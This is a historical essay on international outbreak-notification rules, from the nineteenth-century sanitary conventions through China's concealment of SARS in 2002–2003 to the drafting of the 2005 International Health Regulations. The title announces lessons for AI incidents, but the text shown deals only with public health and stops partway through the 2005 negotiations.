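# Concealed outbreaks, international disease-reporting rules, and what they suggest for AI incidents

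## What outbreak notification is and what the rules required before 2003

Outbreak notification is a government's official report of a disease event to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. The International Health Regulations (IHR) set out when governments must make these reports. Governments have rewritten the regulations after crises in which they also accused one another of hiding disease. SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome, the epidemic of 2002–2003) and COVID-19 raised the question of whether governments can trade such accusations while they write rules together, or whether one undermines the other. The same question now arises for serious accidents involving artificial intelligence.

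When SARS broke out, the version of the IHR in force dated from 1969, and its central idea was more than a century older. States promised to report certain diseases, and in exchange other states promised to limit their restrictions on trade and travel. By 2003 states were routinely breaking both promises.

### WHO and its power to make rules

Sixty-one states signed WHO's founding treaty in July 1946, and it took effect in April 1948. Delegates from all member states meet every year in the World Health Assembly, which sets policy and appoints the Director-General, who heads WHO's staff.

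The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) gives the Assembly two ways to make binding law. Under Article 19 it can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote, but the treaty takes effect for a member only when that member accepts it through its own constitutional process. A member that has not accepted within eighteen months only has to give the Director-General its reasons. Under Articles 21 and 22 the Assembly can adopt regulations, which bind every member except those that reject them or enter a reservation (a declared exception) before a deadline. Article 21 limits this power to five technical subjects, the first of which is quarantine and other procedures against the international spread of disease. The Assembly adopted the IHR under that clause and the 2025 Pandemic Agreement as a treaty under Article 19.

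Before 1948, states had dealt with epidemics through a series of treaties, each binding only the governments that had joined it. The opt-out procedure was a remedy for the resulting gaps in coverage. Fidler (2005), in *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*, cites a 1947 US State Department complaint that some states in key positions on the world's shipping and air routes had joined only obsolete conventions, or none. In 1951 the Assembly used its new power to replace twelve of these agreements with a single set of International Sanitary Regulations, which it revised and renamed the International Health Regulations in 1969.

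The procedure succeeded in getting states to join. WHO's *International Health Regulations* (1969) gave members nine months to object, and a late rejection had no effect. A reservation was valid only if the Assembly accepted it. The rules came into force on 1 January 1971 for more than 120 states and territories, and the treaty record lists only three of them (Cuba, India and Surinam) as having made reservations. Joining did not guarantee compliance, though, because a government could join by not objecting, without changing anything at home.

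### The bargain of the sanitary conferences

The first international sanitary conference met in Paris in 1851. Cholera had crossed Europe in repeated waves, and each country had responded by quarantining ships and travellers under its own rules, which caused merchants delays and expense. According to Fidler, the European powers concluded that no state could manage the problem alone, and over the following decades they worked out a regime in which states would notify one another of outbreaks of named diseases and restrict trade and travel only as far as science and public health required. They did not adopt a convention until 1892, and it dealt mainly with quarantine in the Suez Canal.

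Article 1 of the *International Sanitary Convention on Cholera and the Plague* (1903) obliged every government to notify the others immediately of the first recognised cases in its territory. The government then had to promptly report the place, date, source, number of cases and deaths, and measures taken, followed by weekly updates.

In return, the reporting state got substantial protection. Under Article 7, a first case could not trigger restrictions. They required several plague cases that had not come from abroad, or an established focus of cholera. Restrictions then applied only to the infected "local area", which could be as large as a province or as small as one quarter of a town. This limit held only while the government there was working to contain the disease. Article 11 stated that merchandise could carry plague or cholera only if something had contaminated it. Importing states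 could disinfect goods they considered infected and ban a short list of items, such as used bedding and rags, but they could not hold merchandise at the border.

In Article 5, the drafters warned that notification has no real value unless each government itself learns of cases in time, and they urged governments to make reporting compulsory within their own borders. The warning applies to every later version of the rules. A state may fail to report an outbreak because it is hiding it or because it does not know about it, and the two look much the same from outside.

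The bargain was never even, because the countries most likely to have outbreaks to report were mostly not the ones whose trade the system was built to protect. Fidler notes that the first diseases listed (cholera, plague and yellow fever) were ones that Europeans and North Americans thought of as coming from elsewhere, and that much of the early law concerned pilgrims to Mecca and shipping from Asia. No disease historically common in Europe entered the main convention until 1926, when states added typhus and smallpox.

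### What the 1969 rules required

The 1969 version kept this design and tightened the timetable. It covered cholera, plague, smallpox and yellow fever, though the Assembly removed smallpox in 1981 after its eradication. Under Article 3, a national health administration had to notify WHO by telegram or telex within 24 hours of learning of a first case that had arisen in its territory. It had another 24 hours to define the infected area. Because the first 24 hours began only when the administration was informed, a government with poor laboratories and few rural doctors could comply with the rules while an epidemic spread.

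The regulations also limited what other states could do in response. Under Article 24, the measures in the regulations were the most a state could require of international traffic to protect itself against the listed diseases. Article 47 allowed health measures against cargo only if it came from an infected area and the authorities had reason to believe it was contaminated.

WHO had a limited role. Article 11 required it to pass government reports on to all health administrations. It could investigate a dangerous outbreak only with the consent of the government concerned. A state could take a grievance to the Director-General, then to a WHO committee and finally to the International Court of Justice. But WHO could not penalize a government that failed to report an outbreak or closed its ports without cause.

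### How both halves failed

Complaints about compliance were already common by the late 1960s. Fidler writes that states regularly failed to report outbreaks of the listed diseases and regularly imposed unwarranted measures on countries that had them. By 1976, a specialist he quotes was asking whether it made much sense to keep rules that states broke without consequence.

The most obvious defect was the short list of diseases, which in 2003 still held only the three that the delegates of 1851 had discussed. HIV/AIDS, the worst new epidemic of the late twentieth century, was never on it, so the IHR did not require governments to report cases. Public health officials considered adding HIV but decided against it, partly because states were not honouring the duties they already had. WHO did argue that the IHR barred countries from demanding AIDS-free certificates from travellers, because the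 regulations listed the only health documents a state could require. Governments generally ignored this argument, which Fidler considers legally weak. As Fidler (2004) points out in *SARS*, the short list also meant that China had no legal obligation to report SARS when it appeared.

A second weakness was WHO's dependence on governments for information. Fidler reads the old rules as allowing WHO to use only information from governments in surveillance. The wording of Article 11 is a little looser, since it let WHO share other data from its surveillance programme "when appropriate". But nothing in the article entitled WHO to make a government confirm or deny a rumour. By 2000 WHO was sifting hundreds of postings a day for signs of outbreaks and listing the confirmed ones on a web page, but the law gave it few options when a government refused to discuss a rumour.

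In *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, Cash and Narasimhan (2000) reconstructed in detail two cases of how states were treated after they reported outbreaks.

In January 1991 Peru identified cholera on its coast north of Lima. Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador banned its perishable food, and Argentina banned its fish and called off a football match. The European Community boycotted all Peruvian fish within two weeks and later banned all imports from the country. In April, WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention pointed out that no cholera outbreak had been documented from food imported across a border. Peru lost an estimated 770 million US dollars in trade that year, and its tourist industry lost about 150 million. The embargoes did not keep cholera out of the rest of the continent, where the epidemic had caused more than a million cases and 9,642 deaths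 by September 1994. Peru sought compensation under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the world trade treaty of the time.

India's case was stranger, because it is unclear how much plague there was. In September 1994 a hospital in the city of Surat admitted seven patients with what looked like pneumonia, and two died within a day. Officials declared plague at once rather than wait a week for laboratory confirmation. About half a million people fled the area. India notified WHO as the regulations required, examined departing passengers who had symptoms and fumigated cargo. WHO asked other countries not to restrict trade or travel, but countries across Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean stopped flights, several Gulf states stopped importing Indian food, and Italy embargoed all Indian goods. Most estimates put the losses above 2 billion US dollars. Official figures gave 876 clinically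 diagnosed cases and 52 deaths, but an Indian institute later found that none of the cases met WHO's bacteriological standard. Peru and Viet Nam each had more confirmed plague than India in 1993 and 1994, and nobody restricted their trade or travel because of it.

These figures measure what the outbreaks cost, and notification was only one cause of that cost. Television had shown people fleeing Surat before any laboratory had confirmed a case, and both countries defined cases so broadly that they inflated their own numbers. Much of the damage would probably have followed even if India had not notified the WHO. But a health minister elsewhere who was deciding whether to report would not have separated the causes so finely. Cash and Narasimhan expected governments that had watched India to be slower to report similar outbreaks, which is a reasonable guess, though two examples cannot establish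 it.

Fear of punishment also explains only part of the decline. According to Fidler, rich countries lost interest in the regulations because clean water, vaccines and antibiotics had made epidemics seem like a problem of the past, and because trade law gave them a better forum for disputes over import bans. WHO turned to eradicating diseases at their source and to primary health care. The Assembly had the power to update the list of diseases quickly, but its most prominent use of that power was to remove smallpox.

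### The reporting dilemma

Redrafting the rules could fix neglect, but governments' incentives to report were a harder problem. A government that reports an outbreak begins to lose exports and tourism and to suffer stigma within days. Most of the benefit goes to other countries, which gain time to watch their ports, warn their doctors and stock medicines. The reporting government benefits mainly from WHO's help with containment and the credibility of having WHO confirm its account. If it expects the losses to outweigh these benefits, it has a reason to stay silent, even when a report would leave the world as a whole much better off. Economists call a benefit that everyone shares, whoever pays for it, a public good. In *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, Laxminarayan and Malani (2006) describe outbreak warnings as a public good and observe that the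 legal duty to give them remained weak.

How much a report benefits other countries depends on the disease. Cash and Narasimhan think the world may gain relatively little from a report that costs the reporting country dearly. Their examples were plague in an inland Indian city and cholera in fish exports, where the danger to foreigners was very small. Reporting matters more for a new infection that passes easily from person to person, because a few weeks' warning can decide whether other countries contain their first cases. In both situations, the reporting country bears the cost. The old rules limited trade restrictions to keep that cost down, but once importing states ignored the limits, a government with an outbreak had little to offset the cost of reporting it.

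## Concealment, delay and ignorance: China and SARS, 2002–2003

China faced this choice in the winter of 2002–2003, when a new and often fatal pneumonia began spreading in the southern province of Guangdong. Chinese officials hid much of what they knew about it until mid-April. They also misunderstood the disease, lost time to their own procedures and deceived one another, and these separate problems are easily mistaken for a single cover-up.

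### What counts as concealment

Concealment means knowingly withholding or falsifying information about an event when others need that information to protect themselves. It does not depend on motive, so an official who keeps an outbreak quiet to prevent panic conceals it just as much as one who does so to protect exports. A government can also conceal an outbreak that no rule required it to report.

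A government is ignorant of an outbreak if its doctors and laboratories have not recognised it. A notification is late if it is made after the time the rules allow, even if the government hid nothing. Officials play down an outbreak when they admit it but describe the danger as smaller than the evidence supports, and this becomes concealment if they know the danger is greater. Local officials who deceive their superiors are also concealing the outbreak, but the national government may believe the figures it passes on.

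China could not have missed a legal deadline for reporting SARS in 2003, because the IHR (1969) set none. Whether China concealed the outbreak depends on who knew what and when.

### Guangdong, November to February

The first known patient fell ill in the city of Foshan on 16 November 2002, and cases followed in Heyuan and Zhongshan. According to Yanzhong Huang's *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (Institute of Medicine, 2004), health workers noticed a strange disease in mid-December, and experts who visited Heyuan on 2 January 2003 concluded that a virus was causing it. The Ministry of Health's first team reached Guangzhou, the provincial capital, on 20 January.

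Ignorance, then, best describes the first month. *China Confronts Public Health's 'New World Order'* (Fidler, 2004) divides China's response into three stages and dates the first, an attempt to suppress information, from November. That seems too early, because Huang's chronology gives no sign that anyone in authority knew of an outbreak before mid-December.

On 27 January a joint team from the ministry and the province sent the provincial health bureau a report marked "top secret". Only senior health officials could open it, and none was available for three days. After one had read it, the bureau sent a bulletin to hospitals, but most of their staff were away for the Chinese New Year. The three days were a delay rather than concealment, because nobody at the bureau had yet read the report.

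The secrecy marking is harder to excuse. It barred Guangdong's health authorities from discussing the disease with other provinces or neighbouring Hong Kong, which both needed the information. That was concealment, although the experts did not understand what they were dealing with. Their report did not mention that the disease seemed highly contagious or call for strict precautions, so even if the report had been shared, it would have given Hong Kong's hospitals only a weak warning.

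The public found out anyway when text messages about a "deadly flu" began to circulate in Guangzhou on 8 February. Two days later, the local media carried a notice that acknowledged the disease and recommended fresh air, hand-washing and vinegar fumes. People bought up antibiotics from pharmacies, and some cities ran out of vinegar. Also on 10 February, according to *The Case Against China* (Reader 2006), WHO's Beijing office received an email about a "strange contagious disease" in the province that had already killed 100 people.

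On 11 February Guangdong officials held a press conference and reported 305 cases. They admitted that they had no effective drugs and had contained the outbreak only tentatively. The chronology in WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003) lists the ministry's report that day, of 305 cases and five deaths, as the first official word from China. Huang dates the ministry's first contact with WHO to about 7 February. The ministry had sent its own experts to the province more than two weeks before either date.

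Officials then mostly played down the outbreak. Guangzhou's city government announced on 11 February that the illness was "comprehensively" under control. According to the WHO secretariat's report *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), China told WHO on 14 February that the outbreak was coming under control. On 18 February the chief virologist of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, who had examined two samples, announced that the cause was chlamydia, a bacterium. This looks like an honest mistake, but other Chinese scientists could not easily correct it because only the centre could legally hold virus samples.

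On 23 February, after some newspapers questioned the government's handling of the outbreak, the provincial propaganda bureau stopped all reporting on it. This was concealment, because officials knew about the outbreak and cut off news that people could have used to protect themselves.

By then the virus had left the province. On 21 February a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel while ill. He infected at least twelve guests and visitors on the ninth floor, who started outbreaks in hospitals in Hong Kong, Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. WHO concluded that the lack of open reporting in the earliest phase had made further international spread "almost inevitable".

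The dates do not fully support such a strong judgement. China had announced the outbreak ten days before the doctor travelled, and the news blackout began two days after he arrived. Hong Kong lacked an accurate picture of the danger because of both the secrecy in January and the reassurances in February. A franker account would probably have made its hospitals more alert, but it might not have stopped the sick doctor from travelling. Even Reader, who wants to hold China liable for the spread, concedes that nobody can prove the spread would have been avoided without the cover-up.

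### Beijing, March and April

By 1 March the epidemic was raging in Beijing, where the National People's Congress, China's parliament, was about to meet and install a new government. According to Huang, the city authorities hid the scale of the epidemic from both the public and the Communist Party's leaders. Because of the same secrecy, staff at the army's No. 301 Hospital had little information about the disease when they admitted the first known patient in northern China on 2 March.

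The ministry's dealings with WHO in these weeks are hard to classify. It asked for technical and laboratory help on 10 March. On 15 March WHO declared SARS a worldwide health threat, and the authorities forbade the Chinese media to report the warning. Two days later China told WHO that the Guangdong outbreak had tapered off. On 26 March it raised the province's total to 792 cases and 31 deaths.

The first count stopped at 9 February and the second ran to the end of that month, so the new total does not prove that the old one was false. But WHO had waited almost four weeks for the February figures. The ministry may have been withholding them, or it may not have had them. WHO's secretariat noted that some member states, which it did not name, had trouble getting information from their own provinces.

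WHO's experts reached Beijing in late March but could not travel to Guangdong until 2 April. The next day the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told the press that SARS was under control and that Beijing had had twelve cases and three deaths.

Jiang Yanyong, a 71-year-old surgeon who had retired from No. 301 Hospital, saw the broadcast and telephoned colleagues at other military hospitals. One of these hospitals had admitted 60 SARS patients, and seven had died. Jiang wrote to two television stations, but neither followed up. On 8 April TIME (2003) published his signed statement. In it he also wrote that ministry officials had called hospital leaders together around the start of the parliamentary session, told them that SARS was in the city and forbidden them to publicise it. Another Beijing doctor confirmed to the magazine that staff had received such an order. PBS NewsHour's *China Accused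 of Concealing Extent of SARS Spread* (2003) compared Jiang's total of 106 cases in Beijing with the official count, which had by then reached 19.

Jiang accused the minister of lying, but the evidence is mixed. The army ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals, and Huang reports that the army hospitals withheld their SARS statistics from the ministry until mid-April, so twelve may have been the number the ministry had. The day before Zhang spoke, the State Council, China's cabinet, had declared the disease "under effective control" based on a ministry briefing. Some of the people who repeated this may have believed it. But if Jiang's account of the March meeting is right, the ministry had ordered hospitals to keep quiet, so local officials were not the only ones concealing the epidemic.

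WHO's team received permission to visit Beijing's military hospitals on 15 April according to WHO's chronology, but on 9 April according to Huang. On 16 April the team estimated that the city might have as many as 200 cases, when the official figure was 37. Hospital staff told the journalist John Pomfret that hospitals had moved SARS patients out during WHO visits, according to ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS*. A later TIME profile of Jiang describes doctors who reported anonymously that patients had been deliberately hidden from the inspectors.

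Moving patients out of an inspector's sight is the clearest act of concealment in the episode, because neither ignorance nor delay can explain it. According to Reader, Beijing health workers said the government had ordered them to under-report cases because it feared that WHO would warn travellers away from the capital, as it had done for Hong Kong and Guangdong on 2 April. If so, WHO's travel advice had strengthened the incentive to under-report.

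### Why officials hid the outbreak

In January, under the regulations that implemented China's State Secrets Law, any outbreak of infectious disease was a state secret until the Ministry of Health, or a body it had authorised, announced it. A doctor or journalist who disclosed an outbreak before then risked prosecution.

Article 22 of the 1989 law on infectious diseases forbade officials to conceal epidemics or make others do so. But atypical pneumonia was not on the law's list of diseases under surveillance, so local officials had no legal duty to report it, and the law set out no procedure for adding a disease. China's domestic rules therefore had much the same gap as the IHR (1969). The ministry closed it with a single order in mid-April, which suggests that the gap had been mainly an excuse for not reporting the disease.

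Officials had both political and economic reasons to keep quiet about the outbreak. The Party had chosen new leaders in November, and they were to take over the government at the March session of parliament. Huang thinks the leadership was probably too busy with these preparations to issue any explicit directive on SARS before 2 April. He adds that admitting an epidemic at that moment would have risked unrest and damaged the Party's image. In Guangdong, the authorities reportedly worried that people would spend less over the New Year holiday. The calendar only partly explains the concealment, because officials in Beijing were still hiding cases in mid-April, after the session had ended.

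Huang attributes much of the problem to how China divided authority. Provincial and city governments controlled the money and staff of their own health bureaus, and they could treat the health ministry's directives as little more than guidance. Beijing's city government thought it could manage alone and refused the ministry's help. Officials at every level depended on their superiors for promotion, so they had reason to report good news, and neither voters nor a free press could check what they reported.

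Huang also argues that officials in any country would have felt some of the same pressure. One-party rule alone does not explain what happened in China. Viet Nam was also a one-party state, yet WHO praised it for prompt and open reporting, and on 28 April it became the first country to stop local transmission. But the Vietnamese government had less opportunity to hide its outbreak, which began in a private hospital in Hanoi where a WHO doctor, Carlo Urbani, was examining the patients.

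### WHO's criticism and the reversal of April 2003

On 7 April, while the epidemic was still growing, WHO's Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, said in New Delhi that China should have let WHO's experts into Guangdong earlier. Heads of WHO rarely criticise a member state in public. VOA's *China's Cooperation on SARS is Improving, Says WHO* (2003) also quotes her as satisfied that there was now "good collaboration". In mid-April, after the visits to the military hospitals, WHO accused China of under-reporting its cases.

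These words look mild now, but according to the BMJ's *Global health disruptors* (2018), Brundtland took a considerable political risk in calling for openness. When a later Director-General criticised China in 2021, the health lawyer Lawrence Gostin told the South China Morning Post (2021) that no head of WHO had condemned a member state so publicly since Brundtland.

Governments and newspapers were harsher. The US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, argued that China's behaviour had caused deaths in other countries. The *Wall Street Journal* called on other countries to suspend all travel links with China until it became open about the disease. Two days later, China's State Council held its first meeting on SARS.

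The policy changed on 17 April, when the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, warned officials against covering up cases and demanded accurate reports. President Hu Jintao reportedly acknowledged at a Politburo meeting that day that the government had lied. Every province now had to report each day's cases by noon the next day. On 20 April the authorities announced 339 previously undisclosed cases, and the Party removed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, Meng Xuenong. By the end of May it had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials for a slack response.

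The foreign criticism, WHO's travel advice, Jiang's statement and the growth of the epidemic all came within about three weeks, so nobody can say how much each contributed to this reversal. Huang credits a combination of domestic and international pressure. China continued to cooperate with WHO despite the criticism. On 18 May, Vice Premier Wu Yi, who had taken charge of the national response, met Brundtland in Geneva and praised WHO's work, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Premier Wu Yi Meets WHO Director-General* (2003).

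The dismissals frightened officials into action but did not reliably make them honest. The government held local leaders personally responsible for the number of cases in their areas, which gave them a new reason to lie. Huang describes a pattern in which superiors demanded fewer cases and the statistics then fell. The controls on speech also stayed in place. On 12 May, the day China issued new regulations requiring officials to report health emergencies promptly and truthfully, a Beijing newspaper warned that spreading rumours about SARS could bring up to five years in prison. *Doctor who exposed the size of the 2003 SARS outbreak dies at 91* (Feng, 2023) reports that Jiang lived under state surveillance until he died in 2023.

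WHO declared the epidemic contained on 5 July 2003. The final count was 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths. Mainland China had 5,327 of the cases and 349 of the deaths, and Hong Kong had another 1,755 cases and 299 deaths.

### Whether China broke international law

Fidler argues that China did not violate a duty to warn other countries, though some of its critics wrote as if it had. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act only if it breaches an obligation that bound it at the time. The IHR (1969) covered only a short list of diseases, and WHO's only other treaty, its Constitution, gave members few concrete duties beyond paying dues and submitting certain general reports.

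That left customary law, the unwritten rules that arise when states consistently follow a practice and believe the law requires it. Fidler finds no such custom for disease reporting, because states had handled it by treaty and had complied too poorly to establish a general duty.

Fidler also considers an analogy with environmental law, in which some scholars claim that states must control sources of serious harm to their neighbours. He rejects the analogy because cross-border pollution is so common that the rule is doubtful even in environmental law. It is also unclear what would count as a breach in the case of a disease, given that China did take some steps, in secret, to contain the outbreak.

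Reader tries to derive the missing duty from several sources. In 2001 China ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which commits parties to take the steps necessary to prevent and control epidemics. Reader accepts that this wording is vague, so he uses the IHR and the draft revisions then under discussion to argue that its minimum requirements include reporting dangerous outbreaks in good faith. He cites Article 22 of China's law as proof that the government understood why honest reporting mattered. He also points out that every other place with SARS cases reported them promptly, which he takes as evidence of an emerging custom.

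His remaining argument relies on two older cases. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, a tribunal awarded the United States damages for fumes from a Canadian smelter.

Fidler has the stronger argument on the law as it stood in 2003. The draft revisions were not binding, and a custom that formed during the epidemic could not have applied to what officials did at the start of the epidemic. Reader himself is unsure whether the other governments reported because they felt legally obliged or because it was sensible. Canada had consented to arbitration in the smelter case, but China had accepted nothing comparable for SARS.

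Reader's proposal for future cases is more persuasive. He wants an international tribunal to hear claims for economic losses after an outbreak. It would find a state liable only for gross negligence that showed a lack of good faith, so a poor country that had failed to notice an epidemic would owe nothing. Under that test, China would not be liable for missing the SARS cases of November 2002, but it would be liable for hiding patients in Beijing. But the claimant state would have to prove what officials had known, and in 2003 much of that evidence came from people who had broken China's secrecy rules to provide it.

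## How SARS changed a revision already under way, 1995–2005

In May 1995, almost eight years before China told WHO about SARS, the World Health Assembly ordered the revision that became the International Health Regulations of 2005. By the end of 2002, WHO had proposed most of what the final text contains. SARS gave governments a reason to finish the work and to approve powers that WHO was already using without a clear legal basis. It also made some governments want to limit those powers.

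### The slow drafts, 1995–2001

In 1995 the World Health Assembly asked the Director-General, in resolution WHA48.7, to prepare a revision because new and returning infections had made the old list of three diseases inadequate. WHO held an informal expert consultation that December. Fidler reports that the experts' recommendations included having governments report syndromes (groups of symptoms, such as acute haemorrhagic fever) instead of named diseases, and having WHO use reliable reports from sources other than health ministries. The experts thought governments had little choice about the second, since "in this age of wide media coverage, nothing can be hidden".

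WHO put both ideas into a provisional draft in January 1998. One of the syndromes on its list was "acute respiratory syndrome", and the signs of urgency included rapid spread, unusually high mortality and a newly recognised illness. If that draft had been in force five years later, China would probably have had to report SARS. The draft also proposed a committee that could make binding rulings in disputes, for example when a country with an outbreak faced unjustified trade bans, but this proposal was soon dropped.

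WHO tested syndrome reporting in 22 countries and concluded that it could help a national health service but did not suit international law. Health services found syndromes difficult to report, and WHO could not attach preset control measures to a syndrome as the old rules had done for cholera or plague. By January 2000 WHO was moving towards requiring governments to report any health event of international importance. A year later it was considering chemical and nuclear risks as well.

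Each change of approach delayed the revision. WHO first aimed to finish in 1998, then in 1999, 2000, 2003, 2004 and finally 2005. Fidler blames the widening scope, the need to fit the rules to world trade law, and the old problem of states overreacting to outbreaks. Once the rules covered unknown diseases, nobody could set in advance the maximum measures allowed against each one. WHO instead proposed to recommend measures as each emergency arose.

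### Unofficial reports and the proposals of 2002

While the drafting dragged on, WHO changed its practice. In 1970 the Director-General had published news of a cholera outbreak that Guinea had not reported, and had admitted that the Regulations gave him no authority to do so. From 1997 WHO routinely did something similar. Its informal network of partners collected outbreak reports from any source, and WHO then asked the governments concerned to verify them. WHO formalised the network in 2000 as the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, and the Assembly expressed its support in May 2001.

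Between January 1998 and March 2002 the network identified and investigated 538 outbreaks in 132 countries, many involving diseases the IHR did not cover. Fidler thinks WHO officials were wrong when they sometimes said that the IHR (1969) provided the legal framework for this work. He also suggests that the network's success may have made the revision seem less urgent. Governments had reason to like the arrangement because WHO could check internet rumours before they damaged trade.

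WHO's *Global Crises* set out the new approach in May 2002, six months before the first known SARS patient fell ill. Governments would notify WHO of every public health emergency of international concern, judging whether an event was serious, unexpected, likely to spread abroad or likely to provoke restrictions. A government that was unsure could notify WHO in confidence and assess the danger with it. Governments would have to answer WHO's requests for verification within a short time. If a government failed to report an apparent emergency, WHO would warn other countries itself.

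These proposals addressed much of what was about to go wrong in Guangdong, but the drafters were thinking of earlier failures. In December 2002 WHO's secretariat listed fear of losing trade and tourism as a major obstacle to making the rules work. It expected a first technical draft by the end of the year. Six states, including China, had already commented on the proposals in writing.

On 24 January 2003 WHO's Executive Board recommended that the Assembly set up an intergovernmental working group and aim to adopt the new text in 2005. China had not yet told WHO about the outbreak in Guangdong, so SARS cannot explain either the deadline or the decision to open formal negotiations.

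### The two resolutions of May 2003

The Assembly took up the Board's draft in May, while SARS was still spreading in Beijing and Taiwan. WHO's Director-General proposed several additions, under which WHO would take account of unofficial reports, check them, and alert other countries after informing the government concerned. WHO could also send a team to study an outbreak on site, again after informing the government.

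Member states kept these ideas but weakened them. Under WHA56.28, which they adopted on 28 May, alerts had to follow criteria and procedures "jointly developed with Member States". WHO would collaborate with national authorities in conducting on-the-spot studies, whereas the earlier wording had required it only to inform them. Even after watching WHO's experts wait for permission to enter Guangdong, governments declined to endorse visits without cooperation.

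WHO's *Key step forward on International Health Rules* (2003) announced that the resolution "confirms and underlines" the organisation's authority to verify outbreaks from unofficial sources. "Confirms" was accurate, since WHO had already been doing this for six years. But a resolution of this kind could only urge governments to cooperate. The legal duty to answer WHO's questions came only with the new Regulations.

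The second resolution, WHA56.29, dealt with SARS itself. In its draft, WHO's secretariat warned that weak reporting "in a given country" could compromise containment everywhere. It named no country, but most readers in May 2003 would have known which one it meant. The text that WHO's members adopted did not include that sentence. In it, the members acknowledged the "great effort made by affected countries", urged every state to report promptly and transparently, and told the Director-General to use the lessons of SARS in the revision. They also asked WHO to consult affected states closely when it classified areas as having local transmission, and to limit the economic harm.

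### What SARS added to the text

In January 2004 WHO circulated its first complete public draft since 1998. Much of its content was older, because a first composite draft had gone out for review at about the time WHO recognised SARS as a new disease. The table compares the proposals before and after the epidemic, using Fidler's history and WHO documents.

| Feature of the 2005 Regulations | Before SARS | From 2003 onwards |
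|---|---|---|
| Notification of any potential international emergency | WHO's stated direction by January 2000; test questions drafted by May 2002 | Drafters added a short list of diseases that states must always report, including SARS |
| WHO's use of unofficial reports | Recommended in 1995, drafted in 1998, routine in practice from 1997 | Assembly endorsed it in May 2003 |
| Duty to answer verification requests | Proposed in May 2002 | Kept |
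| National contact available at all hours | Proposed in May 2002 | Assembly urged states in May 2003 to name officials immediately |
| Minimum national capacity to detect outbreaks | Proposed in May 2002, with a possible grace period | Drafters set the grace period at five years |
| WHO recommendations during an emergency | Proposed by May 2002 | Kept |
| Director-General's power to declare an emergency | Absent from Fidler's summary of the main proposals | In the January 2004 draft |
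| Human rights protections for travellers | Absent from Fidler's summary of the main proposals | In the January 2004 draft |

The last two rows are the most likely additions from the SARS period. In 2003 WHO raised a worldwide alarm without a formal procedure for doing so, and a procedure was an obvious thing to add. But the only evidence is the timing, and WHO's lawyers may already have been working on both ideas.

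SARS had a clearer effect on the pace. Fidler calls it the "tipping point" of the revision. Mary Whelan, the Irish diplomat who chaired the talks, writes in *Negotiating the International Health Regulations* (2008) that it took SARS to create a sense of urgency, because a single case in a city was enough to damage its commerce as well as its health.

Before SARS, WHO had a timetable for the revision, but it had already missed or abandoned five target dates, and the political bargaining had not begun. So much of the technical work was done that new Regulations would probably have come without SARS, but they would probably have come later, and governments might have given WHO less authority.

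The epidemic also produced some resistance to WHO, as China and others questioned its right to warn travellers away from affected regions. Rushton (2009), in *Global Governance Capacities in Health*, points out that the 2005 text defines WHO's role much more explicitly than the old one, which arguably leaves WHO less room to improvise as it did in 2003. He also doubts Fidler's description of the new rules as a radical break, because he thinks states gave WHO more authority for a very traditional purpose, keeping foreign diseases out.

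### Avian influenza and bioterrorism

Avian influenza came too late to start the revision or shape its main ideas. The large H5N1 outbreak in Asia came to international attention in January 2004, the same month as the full draft. But SARS was over by then, while bird flu was a danger throughout the negotiations, and it also affected the text. In September 2004 the diseases that states would always have to report were smallpox, polio and SARS. An expert group's February 2005 version included human influenza caused by a new subtype. When the Assembly adopted the Regulations, a United Nations release, published by Scoop as *Assembly Approves New Health Emergency Regulations* (2005), named both avian flu and SARS as the recent spurs. Their effects on governments' willingness to agree are hard to separate.

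Fear of bioterrorism was influencing the revision before SARS. It grew after a sect released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and again after the anthrax attacks in the United States in 2001. In May 2002 the Assembly approved work on natural, accidental and deliberate releases of dangerous agents. In January 2003 the Board added a reference to terrorism to the resolution that WHO's secretariat had drafted in December. The subject brought the revision support from people concerned with national security, who had paid little attention to the old IHR.

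One of the hardest disputes in the talks was over a draft article that required a state with evidence of a deliberate biological, chemical or radiological release to give WHO all relevant information, materials and samples. The United States supported the article, but Brazil wanted it deleted, as did Iran, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean members. According to Rushton, developing countries feared that they would have to hand over sensitive security information and that WHO would become politicised. One critic warned in *The Lancet* that governments that came to see WHO's staff as intelligence agents might stop reporting outbreaks or refuse the staff entry.

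A United Nations panel made matters worse in December 2004 by suggesting that the Security Council should be ready to compel cooperation with WHO. Whelan, who was trying to get more than 190 countries to accept binding rules voluntarily, found the threat "problematic". The negotiators had to explain to officials in New York how sensitive the talks were.

The negotiators settled the issue only at their last session. They removed every reference to deliberate release but kept a duty to share information about any unexpected or unusual event that might be an international emergency, "irrespective of origin or source". On the day the Regulations were adopted, the United States formally stated that it understood this duty to cover deliberate attacks. Fidler agrees with that reading, while Rushton says that the parties reached no agreement and left WHO's mandate to investigate bioterrorism uncertain.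 The two views are compatible because a government must report the illness that an attack causes, but the Regulations do not make WHO responsible for deciding whether anyone broke a weapons treaty.

### The negotiations of 2004 and 2005

The working group first met in Geneva from 1 to 12 November 2004, with more than 500 delegates from over 150 states. Whelan had known very little about the subject when WHO approached her in October. The delegates split the text among three subgroups, which could not meet at the same time because small delegations had too few people to attend all three. They ended with a compilation full of square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording not yet agreed.

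Over the winter Whelan and a few WHO officials wrote a new version. They left out proposals that seemed unlikely to win consensus and bracketed only a handful of problems. The regional groups accepted this version as a basis for negotiation when talks resumed on 21 February 2005, and for a few days it looked as if they might finish. Progress then slowed late on a Saturday night, partly because some delegations had not expected to get so far and had no instructions on the remaining issues. The negotiators reconvened on 12 May and finished at about five in the morning on 14 May.

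Several of the remaining disputes concerned how far the rules should bind governments:

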